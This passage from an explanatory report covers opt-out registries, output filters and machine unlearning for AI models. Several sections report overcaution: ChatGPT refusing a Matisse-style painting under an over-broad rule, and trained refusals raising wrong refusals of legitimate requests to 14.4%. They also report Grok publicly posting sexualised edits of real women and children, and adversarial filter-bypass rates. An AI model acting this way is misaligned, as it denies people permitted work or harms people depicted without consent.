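The EU is considering its own registry, which would have more authority than a private list. The European Commission awarded the contract for a feasibility study in April 2025, under the tender *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), and the study came out in July 2026. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the researchers used desk research, interviews, a survey and a workshop. They found existing opt-outs "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and often ineffective, and concluded that an EU registry based on fingerprints could help.

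The proposed registry would use the ISCC to recognise works and could also store industry identifiers such as the ISRC. A rightsholder would compute a work's ISCC, create a record and declare the opt-out. A developer would compute the ISCC of each item it had obtained, send it to the registry automatically and filter out works whose rightsholders had opted out. The registry could also list whole websites that have opted out, so that crawlers could skip them without fetching anything. It would not hold copies of works, sell licences or rule on ownership.

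The study proposes a pilot before any wider rollout. Preiss (2026) reports in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* that the pilot would be a central search tool connected to the industry or national bodies that handle registrations. A music society could then keep its own records, and developers would still have only one place to search. These bodies also know their members, so false claims would be rarer. An illustrator who belongs to no such body would need another way to register, and the study says enrolment should be open to every rightsholder.

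The study includes several cost scenarios. *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, from the academic publishers' association STM, says the project would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies comply. The second criticism is more important, because a registry makes objections easier to find but does not by itself add inspections or penalties. It could help indirectly, since the AI Act requires developers to identify and respect reservations, and a public registry would make it much harder to claim that a reservation was impossible to find.

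The Commission has not committed to the pilot. It will consider its next steps in light of the study and the EUIPO's work on copyright infrastructure, according to *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*, a notice from OPI, Greece's copyright office. The EU is also paying for a prototype, CommonsDB, that instead lists works that are in the public domain or openly licensed, as described in *CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* by Keller, McCarthy and colleagues (2025). Developers could use CommonsDB to find material that needs no permission.

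A do-not-train registry was also among the options in the UK government's abandoned opt-out plan, Pinsent Masons reports.

### A list that companies must check

California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) shows how opting out changes when the law makes a list compulsory. It covers data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Before DROP, people had to write to each broker separately, and most brokers received few requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. Since January 2026, a Californian can send one request to all registered brokers, which number more than 600.

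*DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from California's privacy agency, CalPrivacy, explains how DROP matches people to data brokers' records. DROP hashes the details a person enters, such as an email address or a phone's advertising ID. Brokers download the hashed list, put their own records into the same standard form, hash them and look for identical hashes. Only exact matches count, so a person who registers one email address will not match a record filed under another.

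Brokers have had to process requests since 1 August 2026 and must check the list at least every 45 days. If a broker finds a match, it must delete everything it holds on the person, including inferences, unless an exemption applies. If the broker later collects the data again, it must delete that too. Manatt's *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live* notes that a broker may not contact people to verify their requests, because DROP has already checked that they live in California. The broker must report one of four results to the agency, and users can look up whether their request has one of these results or is still "pending".

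| Status | What the broker found | What it may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | A match | Data that an exemption lets it keep |
| Record exempted | A match | Data that the law permits it to keep |
| Record opted out of sale | One identifier shared by several people | Everything, but it may not sell or share it |
| Record not found | No match | Possibly data under details that the person did not enter |
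| Pending | Nothing yet | Everything |

The rule for shared identifiers handles uncertain matches sensibly. When a phone number could belong to either of two people, the broker stops selling both records but deletes neither. AI developers could treat doubtful fingerprint matches similarly, keeping the item out of training without deleting it until someone has checked the match.

Brokers face a fine of $200 per day for each request they ignore. A broker that failed to process 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Independent audits begin in 2028 and recur every three years. Brokers also pay for the system through an annual fee, which will rise from $6,000 to $9,500 in January 2027. With more than 600 brokers, even the lower fee brings in at least $3.6 million a year. An AI registry could charge developers a similar fee.

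Most penalties so far have been for failing to register. In September 2026, for example, a Virginia-based broker agreed to pay $36,400 and to honour DROP requests, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. An August decision against LocateSmarter, a broker in Iowa, went beyond registration. The company had also required people to provide part of their Social Security number to stop it from selling their data, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *ICYMI* (2026).

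More than 600,000 Californians had used DROP by late November, and each had obtained over 200 deletions on average, according to Smalley (2026) in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*. That is at least 120 million deletions in under four months. On average, about a third of the brokers reported a deletion for each user. The voluntary AI registries have published no comparable figures.

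However, as Tobin (2026) points out in *The Fine Print*, on a privacy app's blog, the brokers report these deletions themselves. "Deleted" also covers only data that no exemption protects. The law does not count publicly available information as personal information, so DROP would be of little use against AI training on public web pages. A company that scrapes the web for its own model and does not sell the data would probably not count as a broker either.

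### What the list itself reveals

DROP can hide the details on its list by hashing them, because an email address is always the same string of characters and so always produces the same hash. This protection is limited because every company that checks such a list must be able to compute the hashes, so it can also hash guesses and see which ones appear. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and an ordinary computer could hash all of them within hours.

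Faces are much harder to protect, because no two photographs of a person are identical and an exact hash of one will not match another. A registry of faces needs learned similarity, which relies on a stored numerical description of each face that software can use to recognise the person elsewhere. If the operator sends these descriptions to every developer, it gives them the means to identify the people who opted out. If the descriptions leak, those people cannot change their faces as they would a password.

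To find the woman in the group photograph, a developer would have to run face recognition on every face in its dataset, including those of people who never registered. The GDPR applies its stricter rules for special categories of data to biometric data used to identify someone. Blurring all faces before training would protect her without a registry, but it would make the data useless for some purposes, such as teaching a model to draw realistic people.

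A list of names is easier to search but less precise. It would miss the woman in the stranger's photograph, which probably has no caption naming her, and it would match everyone who shares her name. For works, the privacy risk is much smaller, because a fingerprint of a published drawing reveals little about the person who drew it.

### Entries made after training

A registry can only affect datasets that a developer has not yet checked against it. Stability removed registered images from the training data for its new models but did not change earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. An artist who finds the registry because a model already imitates her work is therefore too late to keep her work out of that model.

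DROP handles late requests by requiring brokers to check back every 45 days, which works because a broker can delete a row from a database at any time. A developer could likewise check its stored datasets before each training run and permanently delete new matches. That would limit the delay to one generation of models. It would not help if the developer stopped checking between runs or trained the next model on the old one's outputs, which have no registered fingerprint even when they resemble a registered drawing.

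## Blocking names, faces and styles when a model is used

Inference-time blocking stops certain outputs when people use a model, without changing what the model has learned. An operator can use it even after the model has learned from someone's work or picture, and can often apply a block within hours. It suits the falsely accused man best. European data protection law can require a developer that cannot retrain its model to block outputs instead.

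### From the prompt to the answer

A prompt filter checks a request before it reaches the model. The simplest kind compares the words of the request with a list of names, called a blocklist. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the image generator's risks and safeguards, describes blocklists for public figures and living artists. A person who wants to be on such a list only has to supply a name and its usual spellings. Newer filters use a language model to judge the whole request, so they can catch some requests that don't contain the name. But a prompt filter checks only what the user typed, and an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew public figures the user hadn't named.

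A system instruction is text that the operator puts in front of every conversation, usually hidden from the user. The operator can add an objection to it as a sentence in ordinary language, which applies from the next conversation. It has no room for thousands of names, so it mostly contains general rules. In 2023, ChatGPT rewrote requests before passing them to DALL·E 3, and a request for LeBron James as a jockey became "a professional basketball player as a jockey". The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* describes a similar rule for art, under which ChatGPT could replace the names of artists from the last 100 years with adjectives for their style. This rule covered more artists than OpenAI's public promise, which was about living artists. When Craner (2023), who runs workshops on AI, asked for a painting in the style of Matisse, who died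 in 1954, ChatGPT declined because he was "a relatively recent artist".

Developers can also train a model to refuse a type of request by showing it many examples paired with refusals. Because this takes many examples, it suits broad categories better than one person's name, and it usually has to wait for the next version of the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) measured the effect of adding trained refusals to filters that check prompts and images. On prompts from human testers trying to break the rules, filters alone let through violations in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding trained refusals cut violations to 2.9% but raised wrong refusals to 14.4%. On prompts that resembled everyday use, it changed both figures by only 0.3 percentage points, so the extra wrong refusals mainly affect people with unusual but legitimate requests.

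Exclusion from retrieval keeps chosen web pages out of the search results that a chatbot receives. The person opting out supplies the addresses, and the exclusion takes effect once the operator updates the search index. Search engines in Europe have had a similar duty since 2014. They must remove certain pages from the results for a person's name, though other searches can still find those pages. Exclusion doesn't prevent false stories that the model invents without a source. It could make that problem worse, because a chatbot that finds no accurate page about the person has only its weights to rely on.

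An output classifier examines the finished answer and estimates whether it breaks a rule. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 compares this classifier with the prompt filter. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automatic grader judged that 685 of the images broke them. The prompt filter caught 77.2% of these 685 images and the output classifier caught 87.3%. Together they caught 96.1%, close to the roughly 97% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The two therefore mostly miss different images, which is a good reason to use both.

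The same safeguards did less well in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and can search the web before drawing. The prompt layer caught 47.8% of the violating images, and both layers together caught 87.5%. However, the model produced far fewer violating images in this mode, so in both modes just under 1% of all test images broke the rules and got through.

| Layer | What the person must supply | How soon it can work | What it wrongly blocks | What it misses |
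|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | A name and its spellings | Minutes to hours | Namesakes | Results that the user did not ask for by name |
| System instruction | A rule in a sentence or two | The next conversation | Cases that the model misjudges | Cases in which the model doesn't follow the rule |
| Trained refusal | Many examples of one type of request | The next version of the model | Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones | Requests unlike the examples |
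| Exclusion from retrieval | Web addresses | The next update of the index | Useful information on the same page | Whatever the weights hold; copies elsewhere |
| Output classifier | A name or claim for text; examples for images | Hours for a name, weeks for a new classifier | Namesakes, news reports and satire | Results unlike the examples |
| Face or voice match | Reference photographs or recordings | Hours, once the system exists | Lookalikes and similar voices | Poor or stylised likenesses |

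### How often filters fail

OpenAI has published error rates for several generations of filters. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covers the company's video generator, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers the image models it released in September 2026. The tests used different prompts and counted failures differently, so the rates do not form a trend.

| System | What OpenAI tested | Violations not blocked | Acceptable content refused |
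|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o images, March 2025, all layers | Prompts from human testers | 2.9% of prompts | 14.4% |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | Sexual content with use of a likeness | 1.6% of violating videos | 2.4% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Prompts designed to break the rules | 3.9% of violating images | Not reported |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 in thinking mode, April 2026 | The same prompts, repeated | 12.5% of violating images | Not reported |
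| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026, main model | Prompts designed to break the rules | 1.09% of prompts | Not reported |

In the September 2026 test, the older Images 2.0 model let through 1.64%, but the improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The new model let through 1.64% in the category closest to an opt-out request, which mixed "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire and other leftover cases. At that rate, 100,000 comparable attempts would produce about 1,640 forbidden pictures.

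None of these tests measured whether a block on a particular person worked, so a company could score well on all of them and still fail to protect the woman in the group photograph. The 2026 cards also omit wrong refusals, so readers can't tell whether the filters became more accurate or only stricter.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reported the same for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. TechSpot also listed Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter stopped the output regardless of context, and Hood's name was probably the first on the list.

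ChatGPT had generated a false claim that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was in fact the whistleblower. He threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI put a filter on his name. In a similar case, ChatGPT had generated a false claim that Turley sexually harassed someone on a trip that never took place, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist.

The filter stopped the false stories, but it also stopped true ones, including the fact that Hood had exposed the bribery. It affected everyone with the same name too. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who changed their name in ChatGPT to David Mayer, and the chatbot would not acknowledge the name. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Blocks Certain Names, Raising Concerns Over AI Content Filters* adds that such blocks could interrupt the work of teachers and developers, whose material may contain a blocked name.

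OpenAI said its system had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT's 'David Mayer' Glitch Resolved, But Broader Questions Persist*. It unblocked that name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* found others still blocked. A more precise filter would block Brian Hood's name only when an answer claims he committed a crime. This would allow answers about other people with his name, but the software would have to work out which Brian Hood an answer meant and whether it accused him, so it would miss more accusations than a filter that blocks the name outright.

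The error message also revealed which names were blocked, as users tried one name after another and shared the results. In the forum thread *Why does ChatGPT throw an error when outputting David Mayer*, they discussed a theory that these people had filed erasure requests under the GDPR, which seems to have been wrong at least for Mayer. Blocking the names thus drew attention to people who wanted less of it and led users to speculate about their motives.

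Keeping the list secret or hashing it does not hide who is on it, because anyone can test a name by asking the chatbot about it. The operator could leave out the blocked passage without showing an error message, but then users would not know that an answer was incomplete. A general rule reveals less about who has objected. If a chatbot declined to accuse any private person of a crime without a reliable source, it would treat people who had objected the same as people who had not. The CNIL's preference for general rules over blacklists therefore makes sense, although a general rule cannot satisfy someone who wants no mention at all.

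### Matching a face

To block a face, an operator needs photographs of it. Software turns them into a template, the same kind of numerical description that a registry of faces would store. The system then compares each face in a new image with the stored templates and blocks the image if the difference from any template falls below a threshold. Voice matching works the same way with recordings.

As with picture fingerprints, a looser threshold catches more true matches, such as pictures in profile, but also blocks more strangers. Suppose a service protects 10,000 people and checks 10 million unrelated faces a day. If the system wrongly matches one in a million pairs of faces, each unrelated face has about a 1% chance of matching somebody on the list, so the service wrongly blocks about 100,000 faces a day. A threshold that allows one false match in 100 million pairs would cut this to about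 1,000, but it would miss more pictures of the people on the list. Someone who closely resembles a protected person may also be blocked every time he tries to make a picture of himself.

OpenAI faced a comparable choice with a classifier that estimates whether an uploaded photograph shows a child, and set it to treat doubtful cases as children. As a result, the classifier found 97% of the photographs of children in a test of nearly 4,000 images, but a fifth of the images it labelled as children did not show children. It recognised only 77.6% of the adults as adults. This setting is sensible for child protection, but it would block a good deal of lawful satire if applied to a politician who objects to pictures of himself.

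The operator has to keep the template for as long as the block lasts, because new faces have to be compared with it. As with a registry of faces, the woman in the group photograph could get protection only by handing over biometric data.

### Public figures and consent in Sora 2

OpenAI's default for public figures has changed twice. DALL·E 3 was meant to block them all. In a test with 500 prompts that asked for public figures, none of the images showed one. Of another 500 prompts, which OpenAI chose because similar requests had produced public figures before, about 0.7% produced one, and the system refused nearly 63%. In March 2025, OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, because it saw value in educational, satirical and political uses. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* directs public figures who want to opt out to a form.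 Other people rely on a rule against editing pictures of real individuals without their explicit consent, but software cannot reliably check consent.

Sora 2, which OpenAI launched on 30 September 2025, went back to the stricter default. It did not make videos of public figures from text, and it blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published after the feature was renamed "characters", explains that users recorded their own face and voice, chose who could use them, and could revoke access at any time. They could also see and delete every video in which they appeared, including drafts made by other people.

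This default largely solves the template problem, because only people who want to appear have to submit their faces. At launch, Sora also restricted uploads of photographs that showed people, which protected the woman even if she had never heard of Sora. OpenAI later relaxed that restriction. By March 2026, a user such as the stranger who took the group photograph could upload pictures of other people after declaring that those people had consented, though stricter filters applied to the results.

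Sora started with an opt-out for fictional characters. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, OpenAI would not accept a blanket request covering all of a studio's works, and rightsholders had to report specific violations. After they complained, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, promised them more control over characters in *Sora update #1*, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He admitted that some videos would still get through, and planned to share revenue with rightsholders who allowed their characters to be used. Disney later agreed to license more than 200 characters.

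Dead people had no such default protection. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, describes how users flooded Sora with videos of historical figures doing things they would never have done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) reports that OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025 after his estate complained about "disrespectful" videos. OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures but said that their families should ultimately have control. Other estates could ask for the same treatment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. This favours people whose families have the means to monitor Sora and complain.

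Requiring consent did not always protect living people either. Days later, after celebrities complained, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against copying voices and faces without express consent and promised to answer complaints "expeditiously" (MacRumors, *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*, 2025).

None of these controls lasted long. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported the shutdown on 24 March, a day after OpenAI published its account of Sora's safeguards. The Disney deal ended before any money changed hands. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says outside developers' access ends on 24 September. Anyone who had asked not to appear in Sora now has to make the same request to the companies behind other video generators.

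### Muse and Grok

In July 2026, Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, let users put the likeness of any adult with a public Instagram account into a picture by mentioning the account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that account holders who objected had to opt out, and that Meta did not notify them when somebody used their likeness. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to switch the feature off, and the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta ask for consent first. Meta replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people.

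Some users said that the switch turned itself back on, according to Kanchwala's *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta's AI Image Tool*. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), adds that opting out did not remove pictures users had already made. The setting also applied to an account rather than a face, so the woman in the group photograph could not have switched it off for the stranger's account.

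Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July, three days after the launch, and wrote in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had "missed the mark". Public pressure removed the feature for everyone, which no individual opt-out could have done. But Muse Image can still edit and combine photographs that users supply, so the people in those photographs depend on Meta's general content rules for protection.

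The dispute over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows why such general rules matter. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to depict real women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the images publicly. On 9 January, X limited image generation in its replies to paying subscribers. Days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

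Regulators acted before it was clear whether this worked. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the EU's Digital Services Act. Ireland's DPC opened an inquiry under the GDPR in February.

A personal opt-out would have done little for the women whose photographs users sexualised with Grok. The users supplied the photographs, so it made no difference whether xAI had trained on them, and most of the women had no reason to expect that they would need to object. A rule against sexualised edits of any real person protects them without requiring a name, a face template or an opt-out request.

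### Why style is the hardest target

The illustrator may want to stop a model from imitating her style. Software can compare a name letter by letter and a face by its measurements, but a style has no fixed reference to compare against. It consists of habits in line, colour and composition that vary among her own drawings and that other artists share.

Copyright generally protects an artist's particular works but not the ideas and methods behind them, so anyone may draw new pictures in her style. A generated image can still infringe if it reproduces recognisable parts of one of her drawings. She might therefore win a case over one image but have no right to block others that only imitate her style. Most blocks on style are voluntary, so developers can change them at any time.

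Developers usually block the artist's name instead. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI began refusing requests for images in the style of a living artist, and it kept this rule for GPT-4o's image generator in 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* notes that the rule did not cover studios, and pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli became very popular. A studio's look can owe a great deal to one living person, as Ghibli's does to the director Hayao Miyazaki, who was 84 at the time. OpenAI's cards for its 2026 image models mention neither artists' styles nor an error rate for blocking them.

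A name block helps only artists whose names a model has linked to a style, and it leaves much of the style available. In 2023, ChatGPT replaced an artist's name with adjectives that described the style the user had asked for. This helps an artist somewhat if she objects to the use of her name as a label, but does little for one who fears competition from cheap imitations.

An output classifier could try to recognise the style itself. The illustrator would have to supply many drawings, and somebody would have to decide how similar is too similar. A loose threshold would also block pictures that resemble the work of her teachers or of others who draw like her. A developer that let her claim all of that would give her a broader right against the model's users than copyright gives her against a human imitator.

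Marketplaces can add their own rules. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* forbids contributors of AI-generated content from using artists' names, or wording such as "in the style of", in their titles, keywords and prompts. Adobe can read the titles and keywords, but it would struggle to verify a prompt typed into another company's tool.

### Where a block stops applying

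Most filters are separate programs that run alongside a model, so they protect only the service where the operator installs them. Willison (2024) points out in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that ChatGPT's block on names, which included Hood's, applied to the consumer apps but not to OpenAI's interface for developers.

With an open-weight model, whoever runs a copy decides which filters to use. A refusal trained into the weights comes with the download, but others can weaken it with further training. If someone objects after the release, the developer cannot block their name in copies that people already have. The falsely accused man would have to persuade each service that runs the model to add its own filter, and he has no way to reach someone who runs it privately.

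## Retraining and unlearning: removing material from a trained model

A filter does not change a model's weights. To remove the influence of a drawing or an article from the weights, a developer has to train a replacement model or alter the existing weights.

### The model that would have existed

The ideal result is the model the developer would have had if it had never used the material. The training dataset D consists of the forget set F, which is the material to remove, and the retain set D∖F, which is the rest of the data. If A is the training procedure, the developer has A(D) and wants A(D∖F).

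Training programs shuffle the data and start from random weights, so two runs on the same data give different models, and there is no single retrained model A(D∖F) to aim for. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning by probability. Training on an item and then unlearning it must produce every possible model with the same probability as never training on the item.

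Many researchers accept a close match instead. Let U be a procedure that takes the trained model, the forget set and the dataset, and returns an altered model. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these lines hold for every set R of possible models:

```
Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ
Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ
```

No property of the model may be much more or less likely after unlearning than after retraining. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small fixed margin δ. Suppose 20% of retrained models would finish a certain sentence with a man's name, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the share of unlearned models that would do the same must be between 18.1% and 22.1%. If ε and δ are both 0, the probabilities must match exactly, which researchers call exact unlearning.

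Under this definition, the unlearned model should still be able to guess the name if a retrained model could guess it from other material.

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), the report on a research competition, states that nobody knows the values of ε and δ for most approximate methods. Bogen and colleagues add that nearly all the methods that have mathematical proofs were developed for models that sort inputs into categories, and that these methods do not transfer easily to generative AI.

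Researchers also disagree about differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single item can change the model. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) that a model trained this way already meets the approximate definition for one item, so the developer need not do anything. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this because the item still has some influence. The guarantee also weakens as the number of items grows. For the illustrator's 20 copies, an ε of 0.1 could become 2, and the permitted ratio between the probabilities would rise from about 1.1 to 7.4.

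### Retraining, in full or in parts

Retraining from scratch on the retain set is the simplest exact method, but it is very expensive for a large model. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. With 100,000 chips, that would take about 100 days, slightly longer than the GDPR's three-month maximum for a complex request. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

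Repeating a training run costs much less than developing a model, because the developer already knows which training recipe works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models.

No developer would spend $490 million to remove one drawing. Handling 10,000 requests in one retraining run would reduce the cost to $49,000 each. It is cheaper still to wait for the next planned training run, when the developer can leave the items out for little more than the cost of finding them. This helps explain why companies tend to promise to exclude material from future models.

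Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), an exact method that takes less computation than full retraining. The developer randomly divides the data into shards and trains a separate small model on each, with no exchange of information between models. The system answers a question by combining the models' answers, for example by majority vote. If someone asks for an item's removal, the developer has to retrain only the model trained on that item's shard.

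With 20 shards, one request means retraining 1/20 of the whole, but the saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A random request misses any given shard with probability 0.95, so 20 requests all miss it with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. A developer that handles 20 requests together should therefore expect to retrain 20 × (1 − 0.95^20) shards, or about 13. With 60 requests, the figure is about 19, which leaves almost no saving. This fits the researchers' finding that SISA stops helping once requests exceed about three times the number of shards.

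The illustrator could cause this problem alone. If 20 copies of her drawing are scattered at random across the shards, removing them affects about 13 shards, just as 20 separate requests would. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that is likely to attract requests. A developer could put all copies of a picture in one shard, but it would have to identify the copies before training.

The SISA paper defends the method's narrow range by citing research that put deletion requests at around one per million items. At that rate, a web-scale dataset of 5 billion images would receive about 5,000 requests, far more than the 60 or so at which using 20 shards stops saving time.

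With slicing, the developer trains each model on its shard in stages and saves the weights before adding each new slice, so retraining can start from the last saved version that was not trained on the item. On average, this makes a single removal at most 1.5 times faster, because the later stages, which the developer has to repeat most often, are also the longest.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, removing eight items from a dataset of shopping records was 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder task that involves sorting pictures into 1,000 categories, removing 39 items was only 1.36 times faster. The share of pictures whose correct category was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points, because each small model was trained on too few examples.

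Starting every small model from the same pre-trained one recovers most of the accuracy, but the guarantee then covers only data added after pre-training. For an image generator, the illustrator's drawings would probably be in the pre-training data. As Bogen and colleagues point out, nobody can add SISA to a model that has already been trained, such as Llama 3. It is also much less clear how to combine twenty chatbots, each trained on a twentieth of the web, than twenty classifiers, which can vote on whether a picture shows a cat. Recent work such as *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still develops the method for image classifiers.

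### Changing the weights directly

Approximate methods train the finished model briefly with a different goal. Most combine a term that weakens the model's performance on the forget set with one that protects its performance on the retain set, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

Gradient ascent, the oldest of these methods, reverses ordinary training. Training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct next word a low probability. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, usually while keeping it low on the retain set:

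```
minimise  −(average loss on F) + λ · (average loss on D∖F)
```

The number λ sets how strongly the developer protects the model's other abilities. The first term, however, has no lower bound. Cutting a word's probability from one in ten to one in a hundred raises the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in ten million. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of the text long after the model has stopped producing it, and can ruin the model's ability to write at all.

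*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposed a replacement for the forget term, known as NPO:

```
minimise  (2/β) · average over F of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)
```

Here p_old is the probability the original model gave the unwanted text, p_new is the current probability, and β controls how soon the push to lower p_new weakens. This loss cannot fall below zero. With β set to 1, NPO initially pushes as hard as gradient ascent, but once the text has become 100 times less likely, the push is only about 2% as strong as it was at the start. Developers usually add a retain term here too.

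Both methods can stop a model from reproducing a text's exact wording but leave it able to reproduce the content. Triantafillou and colleagues describe research in which models stopped producing the target sentences but still produced paraphrases, because reducing the probability of one sentence had increased the probability of others with the same meaning.

Another approach changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute on the way to an answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles them for the forget set and preserves them for the retain set:

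```
minimise  average over F of ‖h_new − c·u‖²
          + α · average over D∖F of ‖h_new − h_old‖²
```

In this formula, h_old and h_new are the representations at a chosen layer before and after the change, u is a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α weights the retain term. When a question touches on the forgotten subject, the later layers receive something close to noise. Researchers introduced RMU to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. The retain term protects the model's behavior only on the kinds of text that the developer included in the retain examples.

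Newer methods keep these basic ideas but try to limit the damage or make the removal harder to reverse. Xu and colleagues compare several of them.

| Method | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Simplifies NPO by dropping the comparison with the original model | Still has to balance forgetting against other abilities |
| PISCES | Finds internal features that correspond to a concept and edits the related weights | Misses parts of the concept that the features don't capture |
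| ReGLU | Confines the update to a few directions that avoid those the retain set relies on | Needs representative examples of both sets |
| LAU | Alternates between simulating attempts to recover the material and training the model to resist them | Adds the cost of the simulated attacks |
| O³ | Adds small modules for successive requests, with a detector that decides when to use them | Depends on the detector, and adds storage and computation |

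No method is best on every measure. In one comparison that Xu and colleagues describe, SimNPO ranked above RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and usefulness, although RMU suppressed memorised text more strongly. Like a filter, O³ leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who removes its modules gets the original model back.

Work from autumn 2026 aims to make unlearning more precise. *RA²* (2026) tries to preserve knowledge close to the forgotten material, and *TULIP* (2026) chooses for each input which layers to change.

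### Erasing an artist's style

Image models need a different objective. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little at each step until a picture appears. At each step the model predicts the noise twice, with and without the user's prompt, and the difference between the predictions shows how the prompt affects the picture.

Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, use this difference to remove a style. Suppose the prompt is the illustrator's name. Let n_old(x) be the original model's prediction for a noisy picture x without a prompt, and n_old(x, name) its prediction with her name. They train a copy of the model to predict this instead whenever it receives the name:

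```
n_new(x, name)  ≈  n_old(x) − η · [n_old(x, name) − n_old(x)]
```

The term in brackets is the direction in which her name shifts the picture, perhaps towards thin ink lines and pale colours. The minus sign moves the new model's output the opposite way, and η sets how far. For artists' styles, the researchers set η to 1 and trained for 1,000 steps, a tiny fraction of the work of retraining.

The illustrator would not have to supply any drawings, because the original model provides everything the method needs. The method has little to do with her training data, and the developer never finds out which of her drawings the model was trained on. This version mainly changes how the model responds to her name, so it has the same limits as a block on her name.

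Later methods try to erase more while affecting other styles less. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the 2023 method was the weakest at erasing objects among those it compared. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) looks for features inside the model that correspond to a concept, and applies this method to celebrities as well as artists. Neither approach helps the woman in the group photograph much, because the model has probably never linked her face to a name.

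### What removal cannot promise

Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning cannot deliver much of what policymakers expect. A developer can delete particular items from a dataset before training, but a model also learns patterns that no single item contains. If a developer deletes every document with a certain phone number and retrains, the model may still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

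Inferences about people are more worrying. Suppose a developer perfectly deletes a woman's records from a model, but the model has also learned from thousands of people of similar age, address and background. A user enters what is publicly known about her, and the model correctly infers her illness, so her privacy suffers despite the deletion. A user can also paste the deleted information into a prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been removed.

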